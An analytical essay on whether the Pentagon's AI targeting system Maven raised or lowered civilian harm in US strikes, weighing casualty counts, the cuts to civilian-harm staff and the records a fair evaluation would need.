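The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the requirement that strikes there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Bombing was already increasing before Maven arrived. According to figures archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, Trump launched at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in his first year, more than triple the previous year's number.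 Most of his first year had passed when Maven arrived.

Maven may not have contributed to many of the later strikes, since special operators in Somalia reportedly disconnected its first algorithms. The number of US strikes Maven assisted is classified (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*, the version on Airwars' site).

The death counts are also uncertain. Shabibi's totals for the two periods add up to at least 104 deaths in four years. Yet Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, estimates 91 to 167 deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents that the US has confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair. Shabibi's totals therefore probably include incidents with weaker evidence, unless Airwars has since revised its records. It can also be unclear who carried out a strike, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the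 Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that users of the Airwars data may attribute other countries' attacks to the United States.

Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and says that establishing AI's role from a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". The headline is accurate about the order of events, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI caused the deaths. The subheading's claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is more defensible. But it applies to an early version, and Maven's computer vision has improved since 2019.

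### Accuracy against volume

A more accurate targeting system can still harm more civilians if the force using it carries out more strikes. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes and 10 hit the wrong target. It then adopts better software that cuts its error rate from 10 to 4 per cent, but it carries out 1,000 strikes, so 40 hit the wrong target. The supplier can truthfully advertise a 60 per cent lower error rate even though the number of wrong strikes has quadrupled.

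| Strikes | Share that hit the wrong target | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

With ten times as many strikes, the error rate has to fall to a tenth of its old level to keep the number of errors the same.

The best counterargument is that the force might have carried out 1,000 strikes anyway, in which case the software prevented 60 errors (last row). Whether AI helped therefore depends on how many strikes there would have been without it. In Gaza, software reportedly made up for a shortage of approved targets, so some strikes probably would not have happened without it. A commander could also argue, perhaps correctly, that 1,000 quick strikes end a war sooner than 100 slow ones, but testing this requires a count of harm over the whole campaign.

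Maven's scale matters a great deal for civilian harm. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the head of the agency then responsible for Maven said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, and that no rule required the Pentagon to pause and order an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

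Error rates also leave out civilians killed when a force hits its intended target, and more accurate detection would not prevent those deaths. In April 2025, US strikes on the port of Ras Isa in Yemen killed 80 people, by the Pentagon's count. Most of the dead worked at the port. Central Command said the aim was to cut off fuel and revenue to the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen.

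### What the Pentagon's 153 includes

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress says that US operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025. The Pentagon had reported two killed and two injured for 2024. All 153 reported deaths came from three strikes in Yemen in April 2025: five in Sanaa, 80 at Ras Isa and 68 at a migrant detention centre in Saada.

The military usually starts from an allegation and assesses whether its strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians. For these three strikes, it relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources (Finley, 2026, *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year*). It did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, according to Thairath.

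Independent monitors start from local accounts. Airwars collects these, grades their reliability, gives a range where they conflict and tries to name each victim, as it did after Minab. For the Yemen campaign, Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), written by the Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights for Brown University's Costs of War project, counts 208 deaths during Trump's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) cites a third count, by the Yemen Data Project.

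| Source | Civilians killed in Yemen, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 208 |
| Airwars | At least 224 |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 |

When the Pentagon accepts that an incident happened, its death counts can be close to the independent ones. It counted five dead in Sanaa, where Airwars had counted three or four, and 80 at Ras Isa, compared with Airwars' count of at least 84. Most of the difference in the totals therefore seems to come from incidents the Pentagon has not accepted. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen in February 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026), and three cases in Somalia were also open.

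The report acknowledges no civilian harm from the declared US strikes in Nigeria and Syria in 2025, and it excludes everyone killed on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The war with Iran falls outside the year the report covers.

Independent counts can overstate civilian deaths, because an armed group may describe its dead fighters as civilians and a monitor working from public posts may have no way to check. But the official method can miss civilian harm, because officials may never assess a strike that nobody reports. In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. It had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 1 December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

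### A wrong strike recorded as a success

Counting civilian deaths requires deciding who was a civilian. If a force records the men it kills as enemies until someone proves otherwise, it will count the civilian men it kills by mistake as successes.

In Somalia, Africa Command at one point said that 110 air strikes had killed 800 "terrorists". Amnesty International's Daphne Eviatar told The Intercept (2019) that it was not plausible that all were enemy fighters. Amnesty had found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. By early 2020, the command had acknowledged two civilian deaths since 2007, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

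In a more recent case, which remains unresolved, the US military announced in September 2025 that it had struck a weapons dealer for the armed group al-Shabaab. ProPublica reports that villagers told Somali media the missile had killed Omar Abdullahi, an elder known for settling clan disputes. The military released no details. Either Abdullahi was secretly dealing weapons, or the military recorded a civilian as an arms dealer.

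Such records can hide how often a targeting category misidentifies civilians. In a hypothetical case, a force attacks 100 men whom its software has flagged as "armed man in a group". Thirty are fighters and 70 are herders, but the force records all 100 as militants. The families of five herders later prove that they were civilians. The official error rate is then 5 per cent, although 70 per cent of the men were civilians.

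These records would also make a better system look worse. Suppose new software would have left 60 of the herders off the list. Compared with the official record, the software would appear to miss at least 55 militants, so the testers might reject it. Training a new model on the same records would also repeat the mistake.

The boat strikes are an extreme case. The government calls the dead "narco-terrorists", and if everyone aboard is defined as an enemy, none of the dead can be counted as civilians. Officials told Turse that the Pentagon's report found no civilian deaths in this campaign, whereas Airwars and CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) say the count leaves out the campaign. Either way, the figure of 153 includes none of these deaths. A more accurate record would list people whose status nobody established separately from civilians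 and combatants.

### The civilian-harm programme and its cuts

The Pentagon's 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan was meant to catch problems like these. Specialists would map where civilians were before an operation, assess reports of harm afterwards, find out what had gone wrong and use the lessons in training. ProPublica counted about 200 staff in the programme, and Crootof counted about 166. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence coordinated the work.

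The programme had weaknesses even then. The Stimson Center, a think tank, found that the military was still slow to compensate victims and that outsiders had trouble monitoring some of the new policies. Critics argued that the law already protects civilians and that more oversight would make commanders hesitate. Crootof cites research on Afghanistan that casts some doubt on the second objection, because special operations missions there succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This doesn't prove the precautions caused the success, since the missions may also have become easier.

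In 2025 the Pentagon dismantled most of the programme. At Central Command it cut a team from ten people to one, and later refilled a few of the posts for the war with Iran. The centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

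In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials were in effect shutting down parts of the plan and might be breaking federal law (Stars and Stripes, 2026). On the day the findings came out, the commander of the war with Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes (The Intercept, 2026). Because the military has cut the people who check such reports, the lack of confirmation isn't evidence that the reports are false.

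The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. An assistant could help translate local reports or match them with strike logs, which would take nine people a long time. But past assessments often dismissed allegations that later proved true, and an assistant trained on them could make the same mistake. The centre could check for this by testing the assistant on cases that the military first rejected and later accepted. Losing the database will make those cases harder to find, unless copies survive elsewhere.

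The cuts also make it harder to judge AI's effect on civilian harm, because the Pentagon expanded Maven, loosened its targeting rules, carried out more strikes and dismissed its civilian-harm staff at roughly the same time. If deaths rose, any of these could be a cause. Former staff say that the civilian-harm programme would have saved lives. This is a reasonable prediction, but the programme was cut before anyone could measure its effect.

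### Errors older than AI

Crootof argues that the Pentagon's decision-making, not AI, is to blame for mistaken strikes. The US made similar mistakes before it used software this way. In October 2015, a US gunship fired for more than an hour on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Military investigators found that human and technical errors led the strike team to mistake the hospital for a Taliban target. In August 2021, a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

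Crootof writes that in both cases, operators read ambiguous information as evidence that they had a legitimate target. This adversarial framing occurred without any AI, so banning AI would not prevent another strike like the one in Kunduz.

But these cases don't show how often such errors happen, and they came too early to show whether AI raises or lowers the rate. Crootof also warns that AI can multiply old kinds of error because it lets each operator attack more targets. A wrong assumption in a target profile can apply to every building the software examines, not just the one hospital that a crew mistakes for a target.

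Even an older case, the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, is disputed. Crootof blames automation bias and says that the Aegis system had marked the airliner as a fighter jet, the opposite of Kahn and colleagues' account. The two accounts support opposite lessons about trusting machines.

### Records that a fair test would need

The US military says it can't tell which of its strikes used AI. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's technology chief said that computer vision had helped to identify them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. A spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication that AI had played a role, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology chief had described. Airwars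 has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology.

For each strike, a fair test would need a record of:

- which software proposed, identified or ranked the target, with its version, label and cut-off
- the rules of engagement and the level of approval that applied that day
- how many civilians the force expected to harm
- the evidence for the status of each person killed, with "unknown" as a permitted answer

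The force would also have to keep records of the target nominations that reviewers rejected, because a list of completed strikes leaves out the errors people caught. Investigators would need to examine a random sample of strikes, not only those that drew complaints, and do so without knowing which strikes had used AI.

Investigators would need about 280 comparable strikes with AI and 280 without to distinguish an error rate of 10 per cent from one of 4 per cent by the usual statistical standards. Distinguishing 4 per cent from 2 per cent would take about 1,140 of each. The US has carried out far more strikes than that in Iran, but if Maven supported nearly all of them, there are hardly any strikes without AI to compare them with.

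The Pentagon could get around this without another strike. It could give a random sample of the old target files, with Maven's labels and rankings removed, to analysts who had not worked on them. The analysts would decide which targets to approve, and investigators could then compare their mistakes with those the force made using Maven. This would measure accuracy but not the effect of volume. To measure that, Congress would need the number of strikes and civilian deaths in each campaign. Congress already requires an annual casualty report and could tell the Pentagon to add a column showing whether software had proposed the target. The force would have to record this when it approves the strike.
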